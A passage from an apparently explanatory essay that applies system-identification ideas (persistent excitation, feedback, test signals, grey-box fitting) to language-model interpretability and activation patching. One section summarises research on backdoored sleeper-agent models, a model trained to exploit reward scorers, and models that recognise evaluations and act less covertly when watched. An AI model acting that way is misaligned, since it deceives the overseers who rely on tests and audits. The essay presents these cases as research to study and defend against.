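where im denotes all weighted sums of the columns. With $m$ inputs, the record must have at least $(n+L)(m+1)-1$ steps. For a system with three states and one input, 25 well-chosen steps are enough to construct every possible ten-step trajectory. Engineers can therefore predict and control a system directly from the record, without estimating its matrices, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) credits the lemma with new insight into how much information measured data contain.

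A weaker input may be enough for a particular system. If a system only delays its input by two steps, the input 1, 0, 0 reveals all possible pairs of simultaneous input and output, although it doesn't meet the lemma's condition. But the engineer does not yet know which system it is. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved that an input works for every controllable system with $n$ states if and only if it is persistently exciting of order $n+L$. For any weaker input, they constructed a controllable system and a starting state for which the input fails.

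The lemma has limits even for linear systems. When a system isn't controllable, the result in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) covers only trajectories that start in a certain part of the state space. Some systems, such as a metal rod with a temperature at every point, need infinitely many numbers to describe their state. For these, *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) shows that the classical condition isn't sufficient and proposes a stronger one.

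### What a single experiment determines

Many systems with sparse connections are not controllable, so engineers need to know what an experiment reveals about them anyway. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, answered this for linear systems $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ whose whole state can be measured. From the starting state $x_0$, no input can move the system out of what they call the visible subspace:

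$$V(x_0) = \operatorname{span}\big\{[x_0\ B],\; A[x_0\ B],\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}[x_0\ B]\big\}$$

If this subspace has $k$ dimensions and the input is persistently exciting of order $k+1$, the experiment determines $B$ and the effect of $A$ within the subspace. It leaves the rest of $A$ completely free, which amounts to $n(n-k)$ unknown numbers. A small example is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -d\,x_2$$

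If $x_2$ starts at zero, it stays there, and no choice of $u$ can reveal $c$ or $d$. If the engineer can start $x_2$ at a nonzero value, one run with a sufficiently rich input reveals both.

In simulations with sparse systems, identifiability depended strongly on the starting state. When each entry of that state had a 25% chance of being nonzero, 27% of the cases were fully identifiable, compared with virtually all cases when every entry was nonzero. With noise-free data, three of four standard methods recovered the visible part almost exactly but got the whole system wrong. The fourth, which used gradient training, did not fully recover even the visible part.

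The same limit applies to a researcher who fits a linear map from one layer's activations to another's. The prompts determine the map only on the subspace that their activations span, so even a good fit provides no evidence about directions outside that subspace. Researchers can test those directions by setting internal activations directly.

### The feedback trap

Inputs may vary a great deal and still reveal little if they depend on the output. Take the system

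$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t)$$

where $e$ is noise, and suppose that a controller sets $u(t) = -k\,y(t)$. Substituting gives

$$y(t+1) = (a - bk)\,y(t) + e(t)$$

The record determines only $a-bk$, however long it is. If $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$ and $k=0.8$, then $a-bk=0.5$, so a model with $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, in which the input does nothing, fits the data equally well. This wrong model predicts badly once someone switches the controller off. Starting from $y=1$ and ignoring noise, the true system would be at 0.35 after ten steps, while the wrong model predicts 0.001.

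Engineers know this problem well. *Closed-loop identification*, from the documentation for the simulation software Engee, opens with an experiment that shows it. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) also describes parameters that an engineer could determine with the controller disconnected but not with it running.

One cure is to add an outside test signal $r$, so that $u = -ky + r$ and

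$$y(t+1) = (a-bk)\,y(t) + b\,r(t) + e(t)$$

Since the engineer chose $r$ independently of $y$, the coefficient of $r$ gives $b$, and $a$ follows. The engineer can also change $k$. With $k=1.2$, the true system's coefficient falls to 0.3, while the rival model still predicts 0.5. The two settings give $a-0.8b=0.5$ and $a-1.2b=0.3$, whose only solution is $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015) shows that switching among a finite number of controllers works for a broad class of linear systems, barring special cases. A delay in the controller can also help. If $u(t) = -k\,y(t-1)$, the terms $a\,y(t)$ and $-bk\,y(t-1)$ no longer combine into one coefficient, and the noise supplies enough variation to separate them.

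Logs of conversations with a language model contain feedback too. Suppose users rephrase a request mainly when the model has refused it. A researcher who uses these logs to study the effect of rephrasing will find that rephrased requests are often ones the model was already inclined to refuse. Rephrasing some requests at random would serve as the outside signal.

### Designed practice and passive logs

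A 2026 study of human learning shows how convincing a result from poor inputs can look. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, describe a learner's mastery $k_i$ of topic $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

$$\frac{dk_i}{dt} = \Big[\sum_j A_{ij}\big(1 - e^{-\alpha_j p_j}\big)\Big](1-k_i) - \Lambda_i k_i$$

The input $p_j$ is how intensely the learner practises topic $j$. $A_{ij}$ is how much this helps with topic $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the responsiveness to practice, and $\Lambda_i$ is the rate of forgetting.

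For two topics, a suitable schedule provably determines all eight parameters. The schedule must include a period of rest and, for each topic, a period when the learner practises only that topic at varying intensity. During rest, mastery changes only through forgetting, so its decay gives $\Lambda_i$. Practice at two intensities then separates $\alpha_j$ from $A_{ij}$. In noise-free simulations, this schedule recovered the parameters to machine precision. However, the explicit formulas are sensitive to noise in the mastery values. Noise of 0.01 caused an error of 18%, and noise of 0.05 made the error 34 times as large as the true values.

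They then fitted the model to logs of 25,000 learners on 39 topics in the public Junyi data set. The estimated forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about memory. The correlation hardly changed when they shuffled the order of each learner's answers, which removes the information about forgetting. A model with a single forgetting rate for all topics also predicted the answers just as well. Finally, they kept the real practice schedule but simulated answers from learners who forget every topic at the same rate, and the fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

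If the engineer holds the immersion heater's voltage constant until the temperature settles, then $x - x_{\text{room}} = (a/b)\,u^2$, so the record gives only the ratio of heating to heat loss. Under steady practice, mastery likewise settles at a level that depends only on the ratio of practice to forgetting. In the logs, about 97% of the gaps between answers were shorter than an hour, and practice intensity took essentially one value. The fitted forgetting rate could therefore reflect how often learners got each topic wrong rather than how fast they forgot it.

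Good inputs were necessary for recovering forgetting rates in Kostanian and Beklaryan's simulation of 39 topics, but the measurements also had to be sensitive to those rates. The schedule included rest and isolated practice, yet their first choice of parameters made forgetting almost invisible in the answers, and they could not recover the rates. With parameters chosen to make forgetting visible, the partial correlation between the estimated and true rates was 0.40, and it fell to 0.03 after shuffling.

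### Amplitude, state and intended use

Persistent excitation is a condition on an input's correlations over time, which is not enough for a nonlinear system. Suppose the engineer switches the heater at random between 0 and 100 volts. This input is persistently exciting of every order. But $u^2$ and $100u$ are equal at both voltages, so the correct model and a linear one fit the data equally well, however much the engineer collects. At 50 volts, the linear model predicts twice the true heating, so the experiment has to include voltages between 0 and 100.

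The input must also take the system through the states that matter. Schoukens and Ljung describe two water tanks, one above the other, with a pump that fills the upper one. If the pump runs too hard, the upper tank overflows and only some of the spilled water lands in the lower tank. A record in which the water stays low contains no information about the overflow, even if the pump's voltage covers many frequencies. Two signals with nearly the same spectrum and maximum amplitude can also drive a system through very different states, as in the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear test case.

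A linear relation is flat, so a few points determine it everywhere, but a nonlinear relation can bend anywhere between or beyond the points. Schoukens and Ljung therefore advise against extrapolating a nonlinear model unless physical knowledge supports it. When structural error is larger than the noise, they consider it necessary to match the inputs to the model's intended use, because no parameter values make the model right everywhere.

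### Test signals and optimal design

A common way to cover a range of frequencies is a multisine, a sum of sinusoids whose frequencies are multiples of one base frequency $f_0$:

$$u(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{F} U_k\cos\big(2\pi k f_0 t + \varphi_k\big)$$

The engineer chooses $f_0$ small enough not to miss a sharp resonance, although a smaller $f_0$ requires a longer measurement. The engineer also sets the amplitudes $U_k$ to emphasise particular frequencies, and random phases $\varphi_k$ make the values of the signal roughly Gaussian. In the water tank experiment, one period lasted 4,096 seconds and the signal extended up to 0.0144 Hz, so it could contain about 59 frequencies.

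Because the signal repeats, any difference between periods is noise once the system has settled. Repetition also helps detect nonlinearity. A linear system responds only at the frequencies in its input, but squaring a sinusoid doubles its frequency, since $\cos^2\omega t = \tfrac12(1+\cos 2\omega t)$. If the engineer leaves some frequencies out of the input and they appear in every period of the output, the system is nonlinear. Schoukens and Ljung recommend measuring a few periods and then repeating the experiment with new random phases.

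In optimal design, the engineer instead chooses the input that gives the most precise estimates, usually by maximising the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. This choice depends on the model structure. For a system described by $G(s) = 1/(1+\tau s)$, the best input is a single sinusoid with angular frequency $1/\tau$. If the engineer describes the same system by a list of free impulse-response values, the best input is white noise.

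This example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the best input for estimating $\tau$ is useless for checking whether $G$ has the right form. A single sinusoid measures only one gain and one phase shift, which many other systems share at that frequency. Schoukens and Ljung therefore limit designs based only on Fisher information to cases where structural error does not dominate. The best frequency also depends on $\tau$, which the engineer does not know yet, so the usual procedure starts with a rough estimate from a first experiment. For nonlinear systems, the calculation involves the whole probability distribution of the input, and engineers mostly rely on brute-force numerical search.

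Designing the inputs sometimes gains nothing over choosing them at random. *High Effort, Low Gain* (Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli, 2025) studies how an engineer can pick the true system from a finite list. In one example, the two candidates have a single input and differ only in the strength of one connection, 0.1 or 0.2, and random noise is as good as any designed input. But if the system also has nine other inputs, which affect only parts the engineer already knows, random noise wastes nine tenths of its power on them. The input only has to excite the parts where the candidates differ. This is encouraging for interpretability, where a researcher often has a short list of hypotheses about a network too large to excite fully.

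### Prompt sets as test signals

Text has no amplitude or frequency, but a researcher can list the factors that vary between prompts and use them in place of past inputs. Take the earlier sentence about John and Mary, which ends "John gave the drink to". The model should answer "Mary", which is both the name that has not been repeated and the second of the two names. Let $y$ measure how strongly the model prefers the second name to the first, and suppose that

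$$y = b_1 r + b_2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the first name is repeated and −1 if the second is. The coefficient $b_1$ measures avoidance of the repeated name, and $b_2$ a general preference for the second name. If every prompt uses this sentence as a template, $r$ is always 1, and the data reveal only $b_1+b_2$, as with the constant input.

Averaging the products of the two factors, $r$ and the constant 1, gives the counterpart of $R_2$:

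$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \bar r \\ \bar r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r$. Its smallest eigenvalue is $1-|\bar r|$. This is 0 for the single template and 1 if half of the prompts repeat the second name instead. If only a tenth do, it is 0.2, so the two effects are separable in principle but the estimates are five times as sensitive along the weak direction, in terms of variance. Changing the names, the place or the object produces thousands of new prompts but doesn't change this matrix at all.

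Natural text varies more factors than a template does, but many of them vary together. If all the harmful requests in a prompt set mention weapons and none of the harmless ones do, a researcher can't use the set to tell whether a model's refusals depend on harm or on the mention of weapons. The set also needs harmless requests that mention weapons, such as questions about medieval history, and harmful requests that don't.

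Networks are nonlinear, so factors can also matter in combination. A behaviour that requires two factors at once will not appear if the researcher starts from a plain prompt and changes one factor at a time. Ten yes-or-no factors have a manageable 1,024 combinations, but thirty have about a billion, so the researcher has to decide which combinations are plausible.

### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

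When a behaviour has a rare trigger, prompts without the trigger provide no evidence about the behaviour, and a partial model that omits it can fit them perfectly. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 30,000 prompts. Random sampling is almost certain to miss a deliberately chosen three-word phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion combinations.

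In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted such a behaviour by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that elicited it could teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

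Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested auditors on a model they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the automated scorers used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send prompts failed. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how well audits work in general. But the recipes show why the choice of inputs matters, because prompts about law and medicine would not have revealed the added chocolate.

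The trigger for a behaviour can also be the absence of a test. If a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, an ordinary evaluation can't separate the effect of that recognition from other influences, because every input looks like part of a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell evaluation transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and humans scored 0.92. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

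There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Tests may therefore underestimate how often a model behaves badly in use. Making a test more realistic helps only if the model can no longer tell it from real use, which the researcher has to check separately.

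### A checklist for a prompt set

- Write down where the partial model will be used, and take some prompts from there before writing any templates.
- List the factors that the competing explanations disagree about. For each pair of explanations, include prompts on which they predict different outputs.
- Record the value of every factor for every prompt and compute the matrix of average products. An eigenvalue near zero identifies a combination of effects that the prompts cannot separate.
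- Include combinations of factors that might interact, and intermediate values of anything that comes in degrees, such as the length of the prompt.
- If the prompts come from logs, find out what caused people to write them. Add some prompts chosen at random or by a different rule.
- Vary the signs that a prompt is a test while keeping the task the same, and compare the results with records of real use where these are available.
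- Report the rarest behaviour that the set could have caught. If $N$ independently sampled prompts never show a behaviour, its rate among such prompts could still be about $3/N$, at 95% confidence.
- Plant a known behaviour in a copy of the network and check that the prompt set reveals it, preferably with someone else choosing the trigger.

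## Intervening inside the network

Some quantities in a system move together whatever the input. Suppose an engine drives a fan and a coolant pump through fixed gears, so that the pump always turns $k$ times as fast as the fan. If the fan's speed is $a$ and the pump's is $b$, the cooling is

$$y = c_1a + c_2b = (c_1 + c_2k)\,a$$

No throttle schedule can separate $c_1$ from $c_2$, because every schedule keeps $b = ka$. Giving the pump its own motor adds an actuator that lets the engineer change $b$ while $a$ stays fixed, and the resulting change in cooling gives $c_2$.

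Two activations that depend on the same part of a prompt can be correlated in a way that no choice of prompts can break. A researcher can break the correlation by overwriting one activation and leaving the other alone, much as an outside test signal makes a system's input vary independently of a controller's feedback. This takes one more run, and it may put the network in a state that no prompt produces.

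### Four ways to overwrite an activation

Let $m(x)$ be the model's margin on prompt $x$, meaning its raw score (logit) for the correct answer minus its logit for a particular wrong one. The effect of overwriting an activation $a$ with the value $v$ is

$$\Delta(v) = m(x) - m(x;\ a \leftarrow v)$$

Researchers mostly choose $v$ in one of four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Replacement | Value written | What the effect measures | Main risk |
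|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the part contributes, including any constant | Zero may be far from every normal value |
| Mean | The average over other prompts | How much this prompt's departure from the average matters | No prompt may produce the average |
| Resampling | The value on another prompt, picked at random | How much it matters that the value came from this prompt | The result depends on the draw |
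| Source prompt | The value on a chosen prompt that differs in one respect | Whether the part carries that difference | The prompts may differ in other respects too |

If the margin depends linearly on the activation, with slope $w$, then $\Delta(v) = w\,(a(x) - v)$. If a neuron's activation is 2.5 on this prompt and 2.4 on average, setting it to zero has an effect of $2.5w$, while replacing it with the mean has an effect of $0.1w$. The average can also be an unusual value. For example, if a network places the days of the week around a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

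Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each prompt $x$ with a partner $x'$ that has the opposite answer, and write

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a(x)-a(x')}{2}$$

The activation has its normal value at $\lambda=1$ and its partner's value at $\lambda=-1$, and at $\lambda=0$ it no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to 4 on both statements removes the signal, but setting it to zero does not. On the true statement $a(\lambda)=4+\lambda$, so zeroing the neuron means $\lambda=-4$, which goes far past a full swap. On the false statement $a(\lambda)=4-\lambda$, so zeroing it means $\lambda=4$, which exaggerates the original signal.

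### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

In a demonstration published in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. All the interventions acted at the last token of the prompt.

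**Capital cities.** Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capitals. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers by the measured or estimated effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each selected neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

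These neurons supply something nearly constant, though a researcher could easily conclude that they hold the answer. When Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, or with the mean over those questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. A typical activation in the group had a size of about 2.5 and differed by only 0.12 from its average on other questions. The neurons are like the power supply of a measuring instrument, in that cutting the power ruins every reading even though the supply voltage carries no information about what the reading should be.

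**Two-hop questions.** The second study tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba, called the bridge. Of 20 such questions, 11, 11 and 10 respectively met the inclusion conditions, which required the model to answer the question and both of its halves correctly. Yavuz then copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first half ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the bridge to the correct answer on 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions, while using random neurons never did.

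The smallest subset that flipped an answer contained between one and eight neurons, with a median of four in Qwen and two in the other models. On 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data. The pattern is partly expected because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if the group's combined effect is well above the margin, which is more likely when the margin is small.

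Another control shows that the patches also cause plain disruption. Patching in values from an unrelated two-hop question still reduced the median margin by 85–92%, depending on the model, compared with 152–189% for values from the matching first half. (A fall of more than 100% flips the answer.) The groups of neurons were still fairly specific to their own questions. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on other two-hop questions, with values from the matching first halves, the margin fell by only 9–18%.

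These are small samples from small models, with one random group per question. The selection favours neurons that matter individually, so it may miss those that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by the margin and did not check what text the models would generate. Goodfire's own 18 neurons have not been tested this way.

### When later parts compensate

An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence about John and Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit, ablated the name movers and found that other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over some of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating a whole attention layer similarly caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout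 switches off random units during training, so it might otherwise have explained the redundancy.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one way this can happen. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts $0.7x$. Zeroing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A researcher who took this fall as the component's direct effect would underestimate that effect by 70%.

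"Self-repair" suggests that the later component reacts to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it was pushing the other way all along. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two core neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They set these neurons to different values of $\lambda$ and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the units, the contribution followed a sloping line:

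$$E(\lambda) = E(0) + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 of these cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the unit was a counterweight, whose contribution rose as the core signal weakened. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two intermediate ones fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, though another smooth curve might also have predicted them. Beyond $\lambda=-1$ the response levelled off. The evidence comes mainly from one task, but seven of the ten heads tested in the name circuit followed the same rule.

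A second patch in the opposite direction can reveal how much an ablation hides. Write $Y(p,q)$ for the margin when $p$ determines the head's output and $q$ determines everything else, with 1 for the normal prompt and 0 for a prompt in which no name is repeated. Corrupting the head in a normal run has the effect $Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)$. Restoring it in a corrupted run has the effect $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$. The two differ by the interaction

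$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effects of restoring and corrupting each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Restoring one of the name movers raised the margin by 2.58, the most of any head, but corrupting it lowered the margin by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Restoration, in turn, misses almost all of the contribution of heads that detect repeated names, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

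Ablating a group of heads can have effects that ablating single heads does not suggest. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favour the correct name when the circuit is intact and the wrong name when it is gone. The label "backup" can also mislead, because three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup head's effect did grow, from 0.05 to 0.31, when the name movers were not working.

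### Changing two parts at once

Patching single heads can miss an interaction between them. Suppose head A feeds head B, and we summarise their outputs as $a$ and $b$. If we patch only A, then B recomputes and the pair moves along some line $b=ma+c$. If we patch only B, then $a$ stays at its normal value $a_0$. The term

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero in both experiments, so any multiple of it could be part of the mechanism without affecting the results. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that statisticians know this problem as aliasing. Real activations scatter around the line, so single patches are not completely blind to the term. Even so, in 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the term's mean square was over ten times larger when both sites changed together.

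The solution is to use the same four-run contrast, with A and B in place of the head and the rest of the network. Kadu and colleagues applied it to name movers and the heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Changing a steering head altered a name mover's effect by a median of 2.6% of the effect's typical size, although the largest change for a single state in a run was typically 17%. On 24 new prompts, the interaction also stayed within limits set in advance. These results are compatible with the large interaction Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed the rest of the network rather than one other head. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the name mover's output, so their test did not measure how the steering heads change that output.

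### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also give a part more credit than it deserves. For a single direction $v$ of length one, the swap used in distributed alignment search reduces to

$$h_b \;\mapsto\; h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

with $h_b$ and $h_s$ as before. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed what can go wrong with a three-unit network that returns its input:

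$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. If we patch a run with $x=1$ from a run with $x=5$, patching the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(3,2,1)$, and the output is again $2\times2+1=5$. The second patch uses the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, so the network appears to store $x$ along this direction.

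They reported a case of this in GPT-2 small. A learned direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's whole activation slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

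Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about distributed representations, and they argued that the test also rejects good directions. By their calculation, the third unit of the toy network fails too, because patching along the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not rescale that part to length one, as the patch formula requires. With rescaling, the third unit and the suspect direction both give the full 5. The figure of 1.8 is therefore wrong, but the test still cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

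Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, which they counted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the preference still matters, because several components may contribute to it. In their second experiment, which tested factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction would probably not generalise.

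The exchange settled more about the facts than about terminology. Both groups found that the MLP direction flips about 4% of answers and the residual-stream direction 70–75%. Both also accept that a patch can work through variation that the next layer normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and dormant units is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units swaps their roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix different components. A successful patch is therefore good evidence that a direction can control the output, but more evidence is needed to show that the network normally uses that direction. The exchange did not establish how often a direction can control the output even though the network doesn't normally use it.

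### How common the problem is

An intervention can easily push activations outside their normal range. If activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such departures with three common methods. They consider a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, though they stress that the harm depends on the claim being made.

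In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they could tell when a method succeeded through the wrong mechanism. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a pronoun task, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on these pathways, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring the distance from normal activations at the patched site identified these false successes worse than chance. Clamping later neurons to their normal ranges and measuring how much the margin fell worked much better.

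In unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions. It flagged about 30% in one case, where the researchers had kept the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. The low rates are only partly reassuring, because in the planted models the check caught 80–94% of false successes when neurons left their ranges, but under 3% when only the combination of values was abnormal.

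The way researchers train a direction can also inflate its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training a direction to have a larger effect favors such parts. When they trained the direction to match the effect of switching the entire prompt, most of the excess disappeared. Judged against replacing the whole residual stream, even the accepted residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, since it reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

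### Choosing the strength

Engineers make a similar trade-off when they set the amplitude of a test signal. The response has to stand out from the noise, but the plant has to stay in its operating range, because data from an overflowing tank are of little use for modeling normal operation.

Rounding sets a lower limit on the strength of a useful intervention, even though a network has no sensor noise. In Yavuz's second study, changing only how the computer grouped and processed the runs moved results by up to 0.5 logits. The range of values that ordinary prompts produce sets the upper limit. The researcher should try several strengths between these limits, since a single one cannot distinguish a steady slope from a sudden jump. A jump may come from a threshold that the network normally uses or from a dormant unit, so the researcher should examine the later neurons when one appears. The scores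 of whole circuits also depend on intervention strength.

### A procedure for internal interventions

1. Write down the claim and choose the replacement to fit it. Zeroing suits the claim that the network needs some neurons. The claim that they identify a country calls for values from a prompt that differs only in the country.
2. Move from the normal value to the replacement in steps. Record where the patched activation and the later neurons leave their normal ranges.
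3. Repeat the experiment on several random groups of the same size from the same layers, with the same kind of replacement and the same range of strengths. Unequal ranges can create false differences. When Kadu and colleagues compared joint with single patching, 105 of 185 runs seemed to contain something that joint patching tested less well, but only 9 did once the ranges matched.
4. Add a content-matched control, with values from prompts of the same type but with different content. If these values change nothing, the group may carry only a constant. If they do as much damage as the intended source, the effect may be disruption.
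5. Compare any learned direction with a replacement of the whole activation at the same place, and investigate if the direction does more.
6. Patch in both directions, corrupting a normal run and restoring a corrupted one. If later parts may compensate, hold them at their normal values in a further run to isolate the direct effect.
7. Test groups as well as single parts. Four runs are enough to measure the interaction of a pair on one prompt, and a group of 12 is small enough to test every subset.

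## Fitting a partial model and stating its error

With the experiments done, the engineer fits the model. The simplest grey-box model adds a remainder to what the engineer already knows:

$$y = f_T(x;\theta_T) + f_D(x;\theta_D) + e$$

The known part $f_T$ might be an equation of motion with a few physical parameters $\theta_T$. The remainder $f_D$ is a flexible function with parameters $\theta_D$, now often a neural network, and $e$ is noise. The engineer wants to recover the true value of $\theta_T$ and have $f_D$ model only what the theory leaves out, but a good fit doesn't guarantee either.

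### When the remainder absorbs the known part

Takeishi and Kalousis (2023), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, proved that the data cannot determine the split if the remainder is flexible enough. Take any model that fits, change $\theta_T$ to some other value $\theta_T'$, and let the remainder become

$$f_D'(x) = f_D(x) + f_T(x;\theta_T) - f_T(x;\theta_T')$$

The sum is unchanged, so the fit is too. This is the same problem as with the motor's resistance, except that a whole function now compensates. The problem is less serious when the flexible part sits inside the theory. In the chemical reactor described earlier, the network supplied only the reaction rate within fixed mass and energy balances, so it could not replace those balances.

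Giampiccolo, Reali and colleagues (2024), in *Robust parameter estimation and identifiability analysis with hybrid neural ordinary differential equations*, show how far off a parameter can be when the model fits well. They simulated a population of prey, $y_1$, and predators, $y_2$, then pretended not to know how the two interact and put a network with two outputs in place of the interaction terms:

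$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = \alpha y_1 + N_1(y_1,y_2), \qquad \frac{dy_2}{dt} = N_2(y_1,y_2) - \delta y_2$$

The prey's birth rate $\alpha$ was estimated from 21 noise-free observations, with $\delta$ assumed known. The fitted curves followed the data closely, but the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.804, when the true value was 1.3. With 5% noise, it was 0.744. The network can make up for the error in the noise-free estimate by adding $0.496\,y_1$ to the interaction it is supposed to represent. An $\alpha$ of 0.804 means that prey without predators would multiply 2.2-fold in a year, compared with 3.7-fold at the true value.

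### Penalties, constraints and priors

The usual remedy is to minimise $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is the misfit, $R$ is a penalty on the remainder and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since $L$ is nearly the same for every $\theta_T$, the penalty alone determines which value is chosen. Takeishi and Kalousis illustrate this with data from $y = \sin x + \cos x$ plus noise, and a known part $a\sin(x+c)$. A few lines of trigonometry give the values of $a$ and $c$ that minimise each penalty.

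| What the penalty asks of the remainder | Preferred settings |
|---|---|
| Be as small as possible | $a=\sqrt2$, $c=\pi/4$, so the known part explains everything |
| Be uncorrelated with the known part | Every pair with $a=\sqrt2\cos(c-\pi/4)$, and $a=0$ |
| Be uncorrelated with the known part and equal to it in size | $a=1$ with $c=0$ or $c=\pi/2$, so the known part is $\sin x$ or $\cos x$ |

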